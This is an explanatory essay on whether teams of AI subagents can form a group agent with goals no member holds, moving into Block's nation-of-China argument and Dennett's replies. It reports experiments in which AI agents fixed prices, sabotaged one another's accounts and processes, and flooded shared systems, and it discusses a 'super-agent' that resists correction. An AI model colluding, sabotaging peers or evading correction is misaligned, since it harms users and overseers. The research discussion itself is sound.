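# Can a society of cooperating AI subagents be a single agent with goals none of its members hold?

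## Agents, goals and groups: the terms of the question

Group agency is the capacity of an organised group to act as an agent, with beliefs and goals that belong to the group as well as, or instead of, its individual members. Philosophers developed the idea for companies, courts, churches and states. AI developers now run language models in teams, in which one model assigns work and others do it, and some researchers worry that such a team could come to pursue a goal that none of its models holds. Whether that can happen depends heavily on what counts as an agent and as holding a goal.

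### How a current multi-agent system works

Automated code review is a simple case, described in *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. When a programmer proposes a change to a codebase, a lead agent, or orchestrator, sends one subagent to look for security vulnerabilities, another to verify that tests cover the new code, and two more to assess the code's style and its fit with the existing architecture. The subagents can work at the same time, and the lead agent merges their reports into a single review. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* gives the same procedure for research questions in a few lines of code. The lead model splits the question, the program runs all the subagents concurrently, and the lead model combines what they return.

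Each subagent works with a small share of the information. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the documentation for developers who build such systems, a subagent normally starts with a fresh context window, which is the text a model can take into account at one time. That text contains the subagent's standing instructions, the lead agent's message about the job, descriptions of the available tools and, usually, a file of general notes on the project. It does not include the lead agent's own instructions, its conversation with the user or the results of anything it has looked up. If a subagent needs a file name or has to know about an earlier decision, the lead agent must put that in the message. A subagent may read dozens of files, but it sends back only its final message, which the lead agent may shorten before the user sees it.

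Developers can loosen these limits by starting a subagent with a copy of the whole conversation so far, or by letting some subagents write to one another directly. Ordinarily, though, no subagent sees the whole job. If the security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that affects the architecture subagent's analysis, the lead agent has to notice the connection and pass it on. Anthropic warns that critical details often disappear after several such handoffs.

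These teams can be large. Subagents can create further subagents, so one request can grow into a tree of agents, and Anthropic offers a separate tool for runs of dozens to hundreds. The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained the orchestrator of its Kimi K2.5 model to delegate to as many as 100 subagents, and K2.6 raised the limit to 300. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes the reward used in that training as a performance term plus two auxiliary terms, one for working in parallel and one for finishing. In systems like this, the lead agent creates members as the task requires, so the group's membership is still open when the work begins. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of how well models orchestrate, makes creating members this way part of its definition of an "agent swarm".

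In all these designs the lead agent has the whole assignment, so if the review team has the goal of producing a sound review, at least one member has that goal too. A goal that belongs only to the group is more likely in a system without a lead agent. Anthropic describes one such design, in which agents read from and write to a shared store of findings and nobody assigns the work. The company notes that outcomes are less predictable in this design because the system's behaviour comes from the agents' interactions and not from a plan.

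### What an agent is

Engineers use the word "agent" loosely. For Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, it means a single language model with a role that a prompt assigns to it. The philosopher Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, asks for more. An agent must meet three conditions:

- It has states that represent how things are, which serve as its beliefs.
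- It has states that set how it would like things to be, which serve as its desires or goals.
- It can act on its environment on the basis of these states, in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

List's illustration is a person who believes that there is tea in the kitchen, wants some, and goes to get it. The conditions do not require a human mind or anything close to one. List thinks that animals, robots and firms can all meet them. The security subagent plausibly does as well, in a modest way: it takes in information about the code, its instructions fix what it is looking for, and its tools let it search. (Whether an instruction in a prompt amounts to a goal is a fair question, and it comes up again below.)

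A subagent is an agent that is part of a larger system and does some of its work. Engineers usually reserve the word for the agents that an orchestrator creates, but in this broader sense the orchestrator is a subagent too. A group agent is an organised group that is itself an agent, in addition to its members. The code review team contains at least five agents. If it is a group agent, the team itself is one more agent and must meet List's conditions as a whole.

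The idea that a group could meet these conditions owes much to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it affects other states and what behaviour it leads to, whatever it is made of. Pain, on this view, is whatever state is caused by bodily damage and causes distress and an effort to get away from the source. Neurons play that role in humans, but something else might play it in another system. List applies the same reasoning to agency and names three kinds of "hardware" for it: biological in animals, electronic in computers and social in organised groups. He suggests that group agents are a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social hardware. A team of language models fits two of these categories, since its members are electronic and the roles and messages that connect them form an organisation. Functionalism removes the objection that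 a group cannot be an agent because it has no brain, but it does not show that any particular group is an agent. The group's parts must also stand in the right causal relations, which is not true of most collections of things.

### One effect, one action, one agent

Many agents together can produce a joint effect, perform a joint action, or make up a group agent. The philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes these three levels, and much loose talk about what a swarm of AI agents "wants" comes from confusing them.

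A joint effect is a single outcome of many separate actions. In an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues on a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. Each tried to get its own jobs through, and they soon flooded the system with programs that queried it 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. No agent aimed to congest the system, and attributing that aim to the group explains nothing more, because the individual aims already account for everything that happened.

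In a joint action, many agents do one thing together. The same researchers had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security vulnerabilities. The agents all had identical instructions, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A team running on the Mythos Preview model found 266 vulnerabilities, and its agents built tools for themselves and began to specialise. Every agent had the goal from the start, so the team's cooperation can be explained without adding a 46th agent. List takes the same view of workers who go on strike and villagers who provide a public good. They act together on a shared aim, but the only agents are the individual people.

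An observer cannot always tell a joint effect from a joint action. Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a pricing game, where each had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, which is plainly a joint action. The researchers then removed every direct channel, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny using a public listings board. They may have been cooperating by other means, or they may have been similar sellers responding similarly to the same numbers.

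A group agent requires more than either of these. The group has to form beliefs and pursue goals as a unit, and keep doing so as circumstances change. A small example is the "actor-critic" program in reinforcement learning, the method of training a program by reward. The actor chooses the actions that the critic predicts will earn a high reward, and the critic tries only to predict accurately. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* that neither part maximises the actual reward, yet the program as a whole seems to do so.

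For language models, we have to imagine an example, such as a team of agents that runs a software business for a year. The business sticks to a strategy while individual agents come and go, finds an alternative when a supplier fails, and drops a product when it sells poorly. If nobody could explain this behavior without attributing beliefs and goals to the business itself, the business would have a good claim to be a group agent. List holds that even deep conflict among its members over the group's direction does not count against a group's agency, as long as explaining what the group does still requires treating it as an agent.

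### What it means for no member to hold the goal

A member-absent goal is one that we can correctly ascribe to a group even though no member has it. Claims that a group has such a goal vary a good deal in strength.

1. Not all members hold G. Almost any organisation with a division of labour fits this description. The subagent that checks style has no aims regarding security.
2. No member holds G. This is the literal meaning of the phrase, and the actor-critic program seems to be an instance. List allows for it in human groups too: in extreme cases, a group may have an attitude on some issue that none of its members shares.
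3. Every member rejects G. Each of them, if asked, would come out against it.

If every member rejects G and the members are consistent, then no member holds G. If no member holds G, then not all members hold it. Neither converse is true. For example, members can all lack a goal without rejecting it because it has never occurred to them.

This matters for AI teams because their members know little about the overall job. A subagent that sees only one part of a task may lack the group's goal just because nobody mentioned it, and might endorse it once told. Evidence that no member holds G may therefore show only that the members are uninformed. It would be much stranger, and more troubling, for a group to have a goal that all its members would reject if they were fully informed.

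A language model can "hold" a goal in two senses. It has an assigned task, which comes from its prompt and lasts as long as the job. It also has trained values, which are dispositions it acquired in training and brings to every job. Developers try to shape these values to fit a written specification. Shen and colleagues, for instance, work mainly with Claude models, which Anthropic trains to follow a published constitution. A model is individually aligned if it follows its developer's specification when tested alone.

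Agents with the same trained values can have conflicting tasks, and they can share a value that none of their tasks mention. In another of Anthropic's experiments, three identically trained copies of one model were given incompatible tasks. Each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first about the other two. The copies disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts to kill one another's processes, although with some models most runs ended in a truce. In contrast, a review team might decline to help its user steal passwords even though no member's prompt mentions passwords. Someone who read only the prompts might conclude that the team has a protective goal that no member holds, but every member has that goal from training.

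Checking the prompts and the published specification would still not be enough, because models also have habits that appear in neither. When 30 agents built on the same model started work on a game at the same moment, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The matching names came from a disposition the agents shared, though they could look like the result of a plan. To show convincingly that a group has a goal none of its members hold, one would therefore have to rule out the members' tasks, their trained values and their shared quirks as the source.

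### The "super-agent" worry

In AI safety, the question arises as a worry about accidents. Jørgensen and colleagues describe the possibility that several simpler AI systems "might inadvertently form a 'super-agent'" whose capabilities and goals differ from those of any individual in the group. They credit the idea to Drexler (2019) and to Hammond and colleagues (2025). The "Super-Agent" design that the Chinese company DeepSeek presented on October 31, 2026 shares only the name, because it is an orchestrator with subagents, built on purpose. Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils ‘Super-agent’ design to handle multiple tasks in parallel* (2026) describes a "Router" that talks to the user and distributes tasks to "Workers".

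Teams of AI agents can do harm without any super-agent. Jørgensen and colleagues mention competing agents that exhaust a common resource, which is a joint effect, and agents that combine individually harmless abilities to get around safeguards and carry out a cyberattack, which could be a joint action. Shen and colleagues study "AI organisations", which they define as sets of language-model agents that have different roles, communicate, and work toward a common goal. They found these organisations served business goals better than single models did but followed the developer's specification less closely. This result is also compatible with there being no agent beyond the members.

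A super-agent would be harder to correct than a traffic jam, which an operator can end by changing the rules of the queue. An agent whose path is blocked tends to look for another. If the goal belongs only to the group, replacing a suspect member may not remove it, and testing the models one at a time would be unlikely to reveal it.

None of this requires the group to feel anything. List's three conditions do not mention experience, and List counts some existing AI systems as agents while treating conscious ones as very hypothetical. One of the best-known arguments about group minds, however, is about experience. Ned Block imagines a nation whose inhabitants together do the work of a brain, and asks whether the whole would have any feelings. Someone could answer no and still think the nation had goals. The two questions need separate answers, and the one about experience comes first.

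## Block's nation of China and the absence of experience

Functionalism implies that if the members of a group interact in a way that plays the causal role of pain, the group is in pain, even if every member feels fine. Many people find this hard to accept, and Ned Block argued in *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) that it is a reason to doubt functionalism. In his best-known example, a nation of a billion people stands in for one person's brain for an hour.

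Block's main concern is qualia, the felt qualities of experience, such as how a pain feels or how red looks. He declines to define them. He accuses functionalism of "liberalism", which means ascribing mental states to things that have none. The opposite mistake is "chauvinism", denying mental states to things that have them. Functionalists had accused their rivals of chauvinism for identifying pain with a brain state, since a creature without a brain might also feel pain. Block thinks functionalists can avoid liberalism only by becoming chauvinists themselves.

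### A mind as a machine table

The simplest theory that Block attacks is machine functionalism, the theory that a machine table describes the mind. The table gives an output and a next state for every combination of a state and an input. Block's example is a machine that sells Coke for ten cents and accepts nickels (five cents) and dimes (ten cents).

| | In state S1 | In state S2 |
|---|---|---|
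| Nickel goes in | No output; go to S2 | Release a Coke; go to S1 |
| Dime goes in | Release a Coke; stay in S1 | Release a Coke and a nickel; go to S1 |

A customer who puts two nickels into a Coke machine gets nothing for the first and a Coke for the second, because the first nickel moved the machine from state S1 to state S2. Block says that no functionalist believes the machine wants a dime in S1 and a nickel in S2, but machine functionalists make the same kind of claim about a vastly larger table of states. They hold that some such table describes you and that each of your mental states is one of the states in it.

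The table puts almost no restriction on what S1 and S2 are. They could be states of a set of gears or of a clerk with a notepad, as long as each coin led to the result the table specifies. The table also covers what the machine would do with coins that nobody inserts. A system can therefore share your table for as little as an hour, provided that during that hour it would respond as the table specifies to any input in any state.

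### From little men to a nation

Now imagine a body that looks like yours but has a hollow head. Nerves from the sense organs run to a bank of lights inside the head, and a set of buttons controls the nerves that move the muscles. A group of little men lives in there, and on the wall hangs a card with a letter that shows the system's current state. Each man has one entry of your table to carry out. Suppose the card reads G and light 17 comes on. One man, whose only job is to watch for that combination, presses button 191 and changes the card to M. He rarely has anything to do, and the job takes hardly any intelligence. Together, though, the men realise the same table as you do, so a machine functionalist has to credit the robot with your mental states. (Block sets aside states that depend on a person's history. A cell-for-cell copy of you could not remember your bar mitzvah, because it never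 had one.)

Block then replaces the little men with the people of China, which he chose because it had a billion inhabitants. Each citizen gets a two-way radio that connects them to the appropriate citizens and to the artificial body. Satellites replace the card, displaying the state letter where everyone in the country can see it. Block sees nothing absurd in a brain that works by radio. He imagines, for example, a business that removes people's brains for cleaning and keeps them in radio contact with their bodies so that the customers can go about their day.

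Other writers had already imagined thinking machines made of people. In "The Game" (1961), a story by the Soviet author Anatoly Dneprov, mathematicians in a stadium pass numbers to one another by simple rules and later learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese, which none of them knows. In 1974 the philosopher Lawrence Davis described a copy of a brain built from telephone lines and offices full of people. Block credits the basic idea to the philosopher Hilary Putnam.

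A billion people may be far too few for Block's example. Sayan (1987), in *A Closer Look at the Chinese Nation Argument*, reports an objection from the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland, who put the number of homunculi at 10 to the power of 30 million or more. Numbers get this large because each entry in the table pairs one complete state with one complete input, and the combinations multiply. A hundred million switches, each on or off, have about that many joint settings. The Churchlands argued that the example loses its intuitive force because nobody can picture such a crowd. Block needs only a possible system, however large, so the objection doesn't affect the logic of his argument. But readers who find it obvious that the nation would feel nothing are picturing a billion people with radios, and it is unclear what we can conclude from their reaction about a system that really had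 your table.

### The Absent Qualia Argument

Block's argument from these examples has four steps.

1. If machine functionalism is true, each mental state is identical to a state in a machine table. A particular felt quality Q, such as the sting of a burn, is therefore identical to some table state, Sq.
2. The homunculi-headed system has the same table as you, so it can be in Sq.
3. There is reason to doubt that it is like anything to be that system. If it is like nothing, the system does not have Q even when it is in Sq.
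4. If Sq can occur without Q, they are not identical. There is therefore reason to doubt machine functionalism.

Because functionalists claim an identity, a single possible exception would refute them. Block claims only a "prima facie" doubt rather than a definite exception. Such a doubt stands until somebody gives a good reason to dismiss it. The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker had already argued that two systems in the same functional state cannot differ in whether they have qualia. If he is right, the third step fails. Block answered him in a separate 1980 paper. Daniel Dennett, another critic, thinks the doubt comes from failing to imagine the system in enough detail.

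### Slowness, floods and fleas

The nation would be too slow to chat or play bridge, because events would be over before it could register them. Block does not see why this should matter. We might meet intelligent creatures who look almost inanimate until we watch them in time-lapse films, and who can make sense of us only by watching slowed-down films of us. It would be odd to deny that they have minds just because they are slow. If someone still insists on normal speed, Block can imagine a faster crowd instead. Such a crowd may be physically impossible, but his argument requires only that it be possible in the broadest sense.

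One objection is that a flood on the Yangtze would wreck the simulation but would not disturb your thoughts if you were far away. Block replies that a bomb inside a computer would also wreck its program, and the computer still runs the program until then. His imagined critic answers that the citizens perceive the flood through their own senses, so neural signals of the kind that count as inputs cause the breakdown. Block responds that whoever describes a system decides where its boundary lies, and he counts only neural activity in the artificial body as input. What a resident of Chongqing sees is therefore an internal fault in the system, like tape that a saboteur has jammed into a computer. If we drew the boundary elsewhere, the same people would form a system with a different table, which would not be equivalent to you, but functionalists need only one boundary that yields the right table.

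One objection is that you might turn out to be such a system yourself. Suppose an X-ray showed that your head contained thousands of trained fleas, each carrying out one entry of your table. Would you conclude that you had never felt anything? Block cannot decide whether introspection guarantees that he has qualia whatever is in his head, but he thinks his argument survives either way. If it doesn't, then on finding the fleas he should doubt his own qualia too. If it does, then a flea-headed Block would have qualia, but supposing that he is flea-headed and has qualia assumes that a flea-headed system can have them, which is what he doubts. He compares this to asking a man who doubts that God exists what he would say if he turned out to be God.

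The reply works, but it makes the doubt depend on anatomy. If surgeons found the fleas, anyone who trusted introspection would have to accept that a crowd can feel.

### Organisms made of organisms

Putnam had anticipated this kind of case in the 1967 paper where he proposed that pain is a functional state. He stipulated that no organism that feels pain can divide into parts that each have the sort of organisation that makes pain possible. He wanted to avoid counting a swarm of bees as a single pain feeler. The same rule would also exclude any group of people, such as a company or nation, from being in pain, whatever its structure.

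Block tries to state the rule precisely. If it excludes only creatures whose parts are all sentient, it does not exclude the nation, because the artificial body is not sentient. If it excludes creatures with any sentient part, it implies that pregnant women and people with sentient parasites cannot feel pain. The best version excludes a creature when some of its parts have the relevant organisation and also play a crucial role in giving the whole that same organisation.

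To show that even this version fails, Block describes a region of the universe where matter is infinitely divisible and some people are much smaller than our elementary particles. These people discover our kind of matter and decide to imitate it. They build spaceships the size of electrons and protons and fly them in formations that behave just like oxygen, carbon and the other elements. Knowing nothing of this, you arrive and found a colony. You eat the local plants and breathe the local air, and after a few years your body is made mostly of these ships. Your synapses work as they did before. Block thinks you would still feel pain as much as before, even though your body now depends on the work of countless pilots.

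He also finds support in a medical case. Surgeons have cut the main nerve bundle between the two halves of the brain to stop epileptic seizures from spreading, and observations of these patients suggest that each half has the functional organisation of a sentient being. If so, Putnam's rule would imply that people with two ordinary brain halves feel no pain.

Whether we credit a system made of thinking parts with a mind seems to depend on how the mentality of the parts contributes to the functioning of the whole. Block rejects the explanation that the nation seems mindless because its parts have too much going on in their own minds. The little men get bored, and they might even discuss how to do the job with more time off, but the pilots have minds too, and you still feel pain when you consist of their ships. The pilots change only your microphysics, and no test in psychology or neuroscience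 would find a difference in you. The little men replace the processes by which you think with a routine of reading cards and pressing buttons. Block suspects that we hesitate to credit their robot with a mind because we assume, not unreasonably, that our mental states depend on our having the psychology or the neurophysiology we have.

So Block does not claim that a whole must lack a mind if its parts have minds. He mentions a case where intuition seems unclear, in which a billion little men each simulate one of your neurons. Popular retellings often turn the nation of China into this unclear case and make it the standard example, with one citizen per neuron. In Block's version, each citizen carries out one entry of a table.

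### How much the intuition can support

Block admits that intuitions are fallible. People once found it obvious that the earth does not move. English speakers tend to reject "The horse raced past the barn fell", though it is a grammatical sentence meaning that the horse someone raced past the barn fell. Intuitions about which things have minds are especially suspect, because no physical thing seems likely to have qualia, and a brain seems no likelier than a crowd of little men.

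However, we know that brains can give rise to qualia, because we have both, so we can disregard how strange it is that tissue should feel. We know nothing comparable about homunculi. Block adds that pain is the best explanation when a person screams and winces, but we already have a better one for the robot's wincing, because somebody designed it to wince whenever you would. He calls it crude behaviourism to think, as some people do, that behaviour as subtle as ours should be enough to remove the doubt.

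The point about winces removes a reason to think that the nation is in pain, but it is not evidence that the nation feels nothing. It also applies only to things that someone built to imitate us. Nobody designed the average company to act like a person in distress, so if one ever did, Block would need a different explanation.

Block's case depends on an explicit principle that we should not accept a doctrine if it has an absurd conclusion that nothing else supports, nobody can explain the absurdity away, and there is no good reason to believe the doctrine. Block grants that someone might still explain the absurdity away. His opponents can also argue that there is good reason to believe functionalism, commonly because it solves the mind-body problem better than its rivals do. Block answers that the best of several bad solutions may still be false, and that the problem may not have a solution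 of the kind philosophers have wanted. A reader who thinks the case for functionalism is stronger than that can accept every detail of the example and conclude that the nation would, surprisingly, have feelings.

### Which mental states are in doubt

Block doubts that the homunculi-headed system has any mental states at all, "especially" qualia. How far his doubt extends beyond qualia depends on what the system has in common with us. He distinguishes Functionalism with a capital F, which defines mental states by what common sense tells us about their causes and effects, from Psychofunctionalism, which defines them by a scientific psychology. That psychology can include processes unknown to common sense.

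Common-sense definitions of mental states can be too easy to satisfy. Suppose our whole theory of pain were that skin damage causes it, that it makes people worry and say "ouch", and that worry wrinkles the brow. To get a functional definition, we replace the mental words "pain" and "worry" with blanks. Pain is then a state that is caused by skin damage and leads both to saying "ouch" and to a second state, which wrinkles the brow. Block points out that a simple machine with artificial skin, a brow and a tape recording could meet this definition without feeling pain. Our actual common-sense theory is much richer, but a crowd could satisfy it and still process information quite differently from us. Block doubts that such a crowd would have any mental states at all.

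He then imagines little men who copy our psychology in detail. One produces items from a list, another checks whether they match stored items, and so on, until every true psychological theory about us is also true of the system. If psychologists found that remembering something consists in storing a sentence-like object, and one of the little men had stored that object, we would have reason to say that the system remembers. Block thinks there could hardly be a better reason to ascribe a mental state, and he accepts that such a system would plausibly have beliefs and similar attitudes.

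Block does not extend this to qualia, because he suspects that psychology does not cover them. Researchers can measure how loud a sound seems as its amplitude rises, but they would get the same results from a system that matched us psychologically and felt nothing. He also argues that red things might look to you the way green things look to someone else, while the two of you behave alike. It is much harder to imagine that you believe one claim and reject another, someone else does the reverse, and no possible situation would reveal the difference. In a note, he makes an exception for beliefs about things like colour. Pain may have two components, a feeling and a functional role. After frontal lobotomies, patients often report that they still have pains but are no longer bothered by them.

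Psychofunctionalism has a problem too. A theory that ties belief to human psychology would imply that Martians who enjoyed our films and read our scientific journals believed nothing if their minds worked on very different principles. Block considers this plain chauvinism. The theory can be loosened, but not so far that anything can count as an input or output. If anything could, a rich hobbyist could rig the economy of Bolivia so that its balance of payments and other quantities changed in step with the states of a human mind. Block takes it as given that the economy would still have no mental states.

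That verdict covers beliefs and desires as well as feelings, and an economy is also a system of many people. Block allows that the second crowd of little men has beliefs because it copies human psychology in detail. That condition is much stricter than List's three, and real organisations do not meet it. Block's argument therefore leaves open whether an ordinary group, organised in its own way, can have goals.

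### Block's recent work on machines

In 1978, Block suspected that qualia might depend on the physiology or chemistry of our information processing, and not on the flow of information itself. He returned to the idea in *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, published online in 2025 and in the journal *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* in 2026. According to the blog post *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), he objects in the paper that many theories of consciousness are "meat neutral", meaning that they ignore the possibility that consciousness also requires the biological processes that carry out the brain's computations.

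Block calls the abstract pattern of causes and effects the role, and whatever carries it out the realizer. Gears and transistors can both add two numbers, and it makes no difference to the addition which we use. In a January 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, Block said that we do not know whether consciousness is more like freezing or reasoning. A computer can compute how a liquid freezes without anything in the computer freezing. Reasoning seems different, since a machine that does the computations involved in reasoning is arguably reasoning. Block also separates phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, from access consciousness, in which information is available for thinking, deciding and reporting. He thinks a machine might have access consciousness without experience.

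Despite the word "meat", Block cares more about mechanisms than materials. Neurons that used different ions from ours might work just as well. His tentative candidate is electrochemical signalling, in which electrical signals inside nerve cells alternate with chemical signals between them. He told Carroll that comb jellies had a purely electrical nervous system, at least at one stage, and that their lineage did not lead to more complex animals, whereas the electrochemical one did. He called this speculation and said the evidence about the earliest animals was in flux. Even if the biology is correct, it would be weak support for his candidate, because chemical synapses might have helped animals learn and behave in more complex ways without making experience possible.

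The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel raises a general problem for such views in *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026). Anyone who allows that aliens with a somewhat different biochemistry could be conscious has to explain why a computer chip's differences rule out consciousness when the aliens' do not. Block allows different ions, so he needs such an explanation. So far he has only guessed at which mechanism matters, and he told Carroll that it is something of a mystery why electrochemical processing should be superior.

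A point similar to the one about winces applies to language models. They learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe their own experiences, so they unsurprisingly produce such descriptions too. Block told Carroll that he would find it far more convincing if developers removed everything with a first-person point of view from the training data and the model still developed one.

Schwitzgebel's book draft *AI and Consciousness* lists Block among the theorists who think conscious AI is far off, if it is possible at all. Block sounded less settled in the interview. He said we have to judge whether an unfamiliar being is conscious by extrapolating from ourselves, either from our computations or from the mechanisms beneath them. He knows of no reason to prefer one basis and gives each a probability of 50%. On those odds, the crowd that copies our psychology in detail has roughly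 an even chance of feeling something. One would expect a lower chance from the 1978 paper, where Block called it "bizarre" to credit a homunculi-headed simulation with qualia.

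## Dennett's reply and the case for conscious groups

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett gives Block's nation of China example one sentence and a footnote. He writes that it relies on "the same misdirection of imagination" as John Searle's Chinese Room, and then discusses only Searle's example because it is better known. In the footnote, he asks readers to imagine how a graduate student from Beijing felt in a seminar where people debated what would happen if someone forced the whole population of China to run a computer program. Encyclopedias often cite chapter 14 of the book when they report that Dennett believed the nation of China would have a mind, but he does not say so in the passage they refer to.

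The report is understandable, though, because Dennett opens the chapter by accepting that, if his theory is right, a suitably programmed robot with a silicon brain would be conscious. If the program is what matters, it should make no difference whether a silicon brain or a nation's citizens run it. So Dennett asserts that Block's example is no reason to doubt functionalism, and his theory implies that a nation running the right program would be conscious. He does not say whether a billion people with radios would be running it.

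In *Toward a Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, which appeared in 1978 in the same volume as Block's paper, Dennett set out an objection that he meant to answer. If psychologists describe a person as an organisation with departments, executives and a press office, they seem to leave out the one who has the experiences. As part of that objection, he asks what it is like to be the Ford Administration and answers, "Nothing, obviously", which sounds like the opposite of his later view. He developed his reply to the objection over the next two decades, and it is also his reply to Block.

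### Imagining the whole system

In Searle's example, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and carries out a computer program by hand. The program answers questions in Chinese so well that nobody outside can tell its answers from a native speaker's. Searle concludes that nothing in the room understands Chinese.

Dennett imagines one of these conversations. A judge tells a joke about an Irishman who gets three wishes from a genie. The man wishes for a pint of Guinness, finds that the glass refills itself whenever he drinks, and uses his second wish for another one. The room replies that the joke is funny but that ethnic jokes are in bad taste. When the judge insists, it explains why the second wish is foolish. A program that could do this would have to recognise the beginning of a joke, put aside its knowledge that magic lamps do not exist, form expectations about the ending and notice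 when the ending defied them. It would also need to know a lot about the judge and about its own responses.

According to Dennett, readers imagine only a small piece of the program and correctly see that it understands nothing. They then assume that more of the same could never add up to understanding. Materialists, who think the mind is wholly physical, cannot accept that assumption, because no single part of a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either.

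Dennett is arguing against trusting the intuition that the room understands nothing. He says only that this is "no longer obvious." When the philosopher Stephen Clark accused him of treating the conversation as proof that computers understand, Dennett replied in *Living on the Edge* (1993) that he had offered no such proof. It was enough for him if readers who had been certain about the room were now unsure.

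The reply fits Block's nation less well than it fits Searle's room. Each of Block's citizens carries out a single entry of a machine table, so no team of citizens has the job of spotting jokes or taking offence. The table reproduces the effects of a mind's inner structure but has no working parts that correspond to it. Someone could follow Dennett's instructions and still doubt that this crowd has a mind. His reply works better for Block's other crowd, in which little men copy human psychology process by process. Block already accepts that this crowd would plausibly have beliefs, so he and Dennett disagree mainly about whether it would have experiences.

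### Ever simpler parts

Explaining a person's intelligence by a committee of inner agents, or homunculi, achieves nothing if each agent is as intelligent as the person. Dennett (2001), in *Are we explaining consciousness yet?*, says the explanation can succeed if every homunculus is more stupid and ignorant than the agent it helps to make up. We can then divide each homunculus into simpler ones until the remaining jobs are easy enough for machines to do, and no part at any level has to be conscious.

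In the 1978 paper, Dennett sketches how this might work. One component, Control, sets goals and directs attention. Another, M, is a short-term memory that receives results from the senses, problem solving and Control. A third, PR, turns Control's instructions into speech. Dennett named it with President Ford's press secretary, Ron Nessen, in mind. The Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, had information that the public could not get from Nessen, because Nessen did not have it. A brain likewise uses much information that its owner cannot report. Dennett proposes that we experience whatever reaches M by the normal routes.

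He tests the sketch against an experiment by the psychologists Lackner and Garrett. People listened through headphones to ambiguous sentences in one ear, such as "He put out the lantern to signal the attack", while ignoring a voice in the other. For some of them, the ignored voice said that the man extinguished the lantern. They could not report what that voice had said, but they were more likely than others to take "put out" to mean "extinguished". On Dennett's model, their brains worked out the meaning of the ignored sentence and used it, but the result never reached M.

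The nation of China satisfies Dennett's rule about stupid homunculi even though its citizens are intelligent, because the rule concerns the work they do for the system, and pressing a button when a certain letter appears takes almost no intelligence. In an ordinary company, by contrast, the accountants have to understand accounts and the lawyers have to understand contracts, and any of them may be a more capable thinker than the company as a whole. We could still explain the company by dividing the lawyers into simpler parts as well, but then we would mostly be explaining the lawyers' minds.

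### Whether anything is left over

If we had explained every function of a mind in this way, Block would ask whether we had explained how pain feels. Dennett answers that nothing more needs explaining. In his view, a piece of information becomes conscious when it is widely available in the brain for remembering, evaluating and acting. Being conscious of something consists in this availability, not in a further experience that the availability causes.

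Dennett compares consciousness to fame. In his example, Jim has written a brilliant first novel. On Tuesday he is about to appear on the cover of *Time* and has an invitation from Oprah Winfrey, but on Wednesday an earthquake destroys San Francisco and people can think of nothing else. Jim does not become famous that week. He had everything that normally leads to fame, but he never received the attention and influence that fame consists of.

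Dennett also uses a group as a model of the mind. In a passage that *Book Review Consciousness Explained* quotes, he asks when the British Empire learned of the truce that ended the War of 1812. Diplomats signed it on December 24, 1814, but British soldiers fought the Battle of New Orleans in January because the news had not reached them. We can say when each official found out, but there is no exact moment when the Empire did. Dennett thinks the same is true of a brain, which has no central place where everything comes together for an inner observer. His comparison is about how information spreads, and he does not suggest that the Empire had feelings.

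The claim that nothing is left over is the most important step in Dennett's reply and the least secure. He argues that explanations always leave out the thing they explain. A model of pain that still contains a box labelled "pain" has not begun to explain pain, and physicists explain gold by particles that are not golden. This is a good point about explanation in general, but once we know about the particles, we can work out why gold is dense and yellow. Nobody can yet do the same for the sting of a burn. Dennett thinks that people who feel this gap are looking for something that does not exist. In *Get Real* (1994), he discusses zombies, imaginary creatures that work just as we do but feel nothing, and says that however hard he tries, he finds them "ridiculous". His opponents find them easy to conceive, so at this point both sides rely on intuition.

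### Block's rejoinder

In *What Is Dennett's Theory a Theory of?* (1994), Block answers that "consciousness" is a mongrel concept that covers several different things, and that Dennett's theory is false of some of them and banal when applied to others. People often sum this up as the charge that Dennett changes the subject, but Block's complaint is more specific.

Block's main target is Dennett's claim that human consciousness is largely a product of culture. Block thinks this is plainly false of phenomenal consciousness, or what experiences are like. Culture affects how a Bach cantata sounds to us, but that doesn't make the experience a cultural invention. People who go barefoot in the Himalayas have different feet from people who wear high heels, yet feet are not a cultural invention. Access consciousness, the availability of information for use, is not one either, since dogs have it. Block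 says access consciousness is closest to what Dennett's official theory describes.

Block's paper shows how one could defend the nation of China thought experiment, though it is not itself a defence, because Block deliberately avoids relying on the claim that a functional duplicate could lack experience. Block could grant that Dennett has explained how information becomes available throughout a system, and that the nation has this kind of availability, and still ask whether the nation feels anything. In the 2001 paper, Dennett objects that anyone who separates experience from availability must accept experiences that people do not know they are having, and he sees no reason to call these experiences.

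That objection is stronger for one person than for a group. We might well doubt that a person has a pain they cannot notice, report or act on. In the nation, though, the information is available, and we doubt whether any experience comes with it. A theory that equates available information with experience removes this doubt only for people who already accept the theory.

### Fewer people, and one neuron at a time

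Sayan answers the Churchlands' objection that Block's crowd would be too large to picture. He says they wrongly assumed that every possible combination of input and state needs its own homunculus, and argues that a far smaller crowd could simulate a human mind.

Sayan wants to restore the force of Block's example by making the crowd small enough to imagine again. Arithmetic illustrates how a crowd could manage with fewer people. A table of sums for every pair of numbers up to ten digits long would need about 10²⁰ entries, but a clerk who knows how to carry needs only the hundred sums of single digits. But a smaller crowd has to divide the work in a more organised way, which makes it look more like the kind of system that Dennett says we should hesitate to call mindless.

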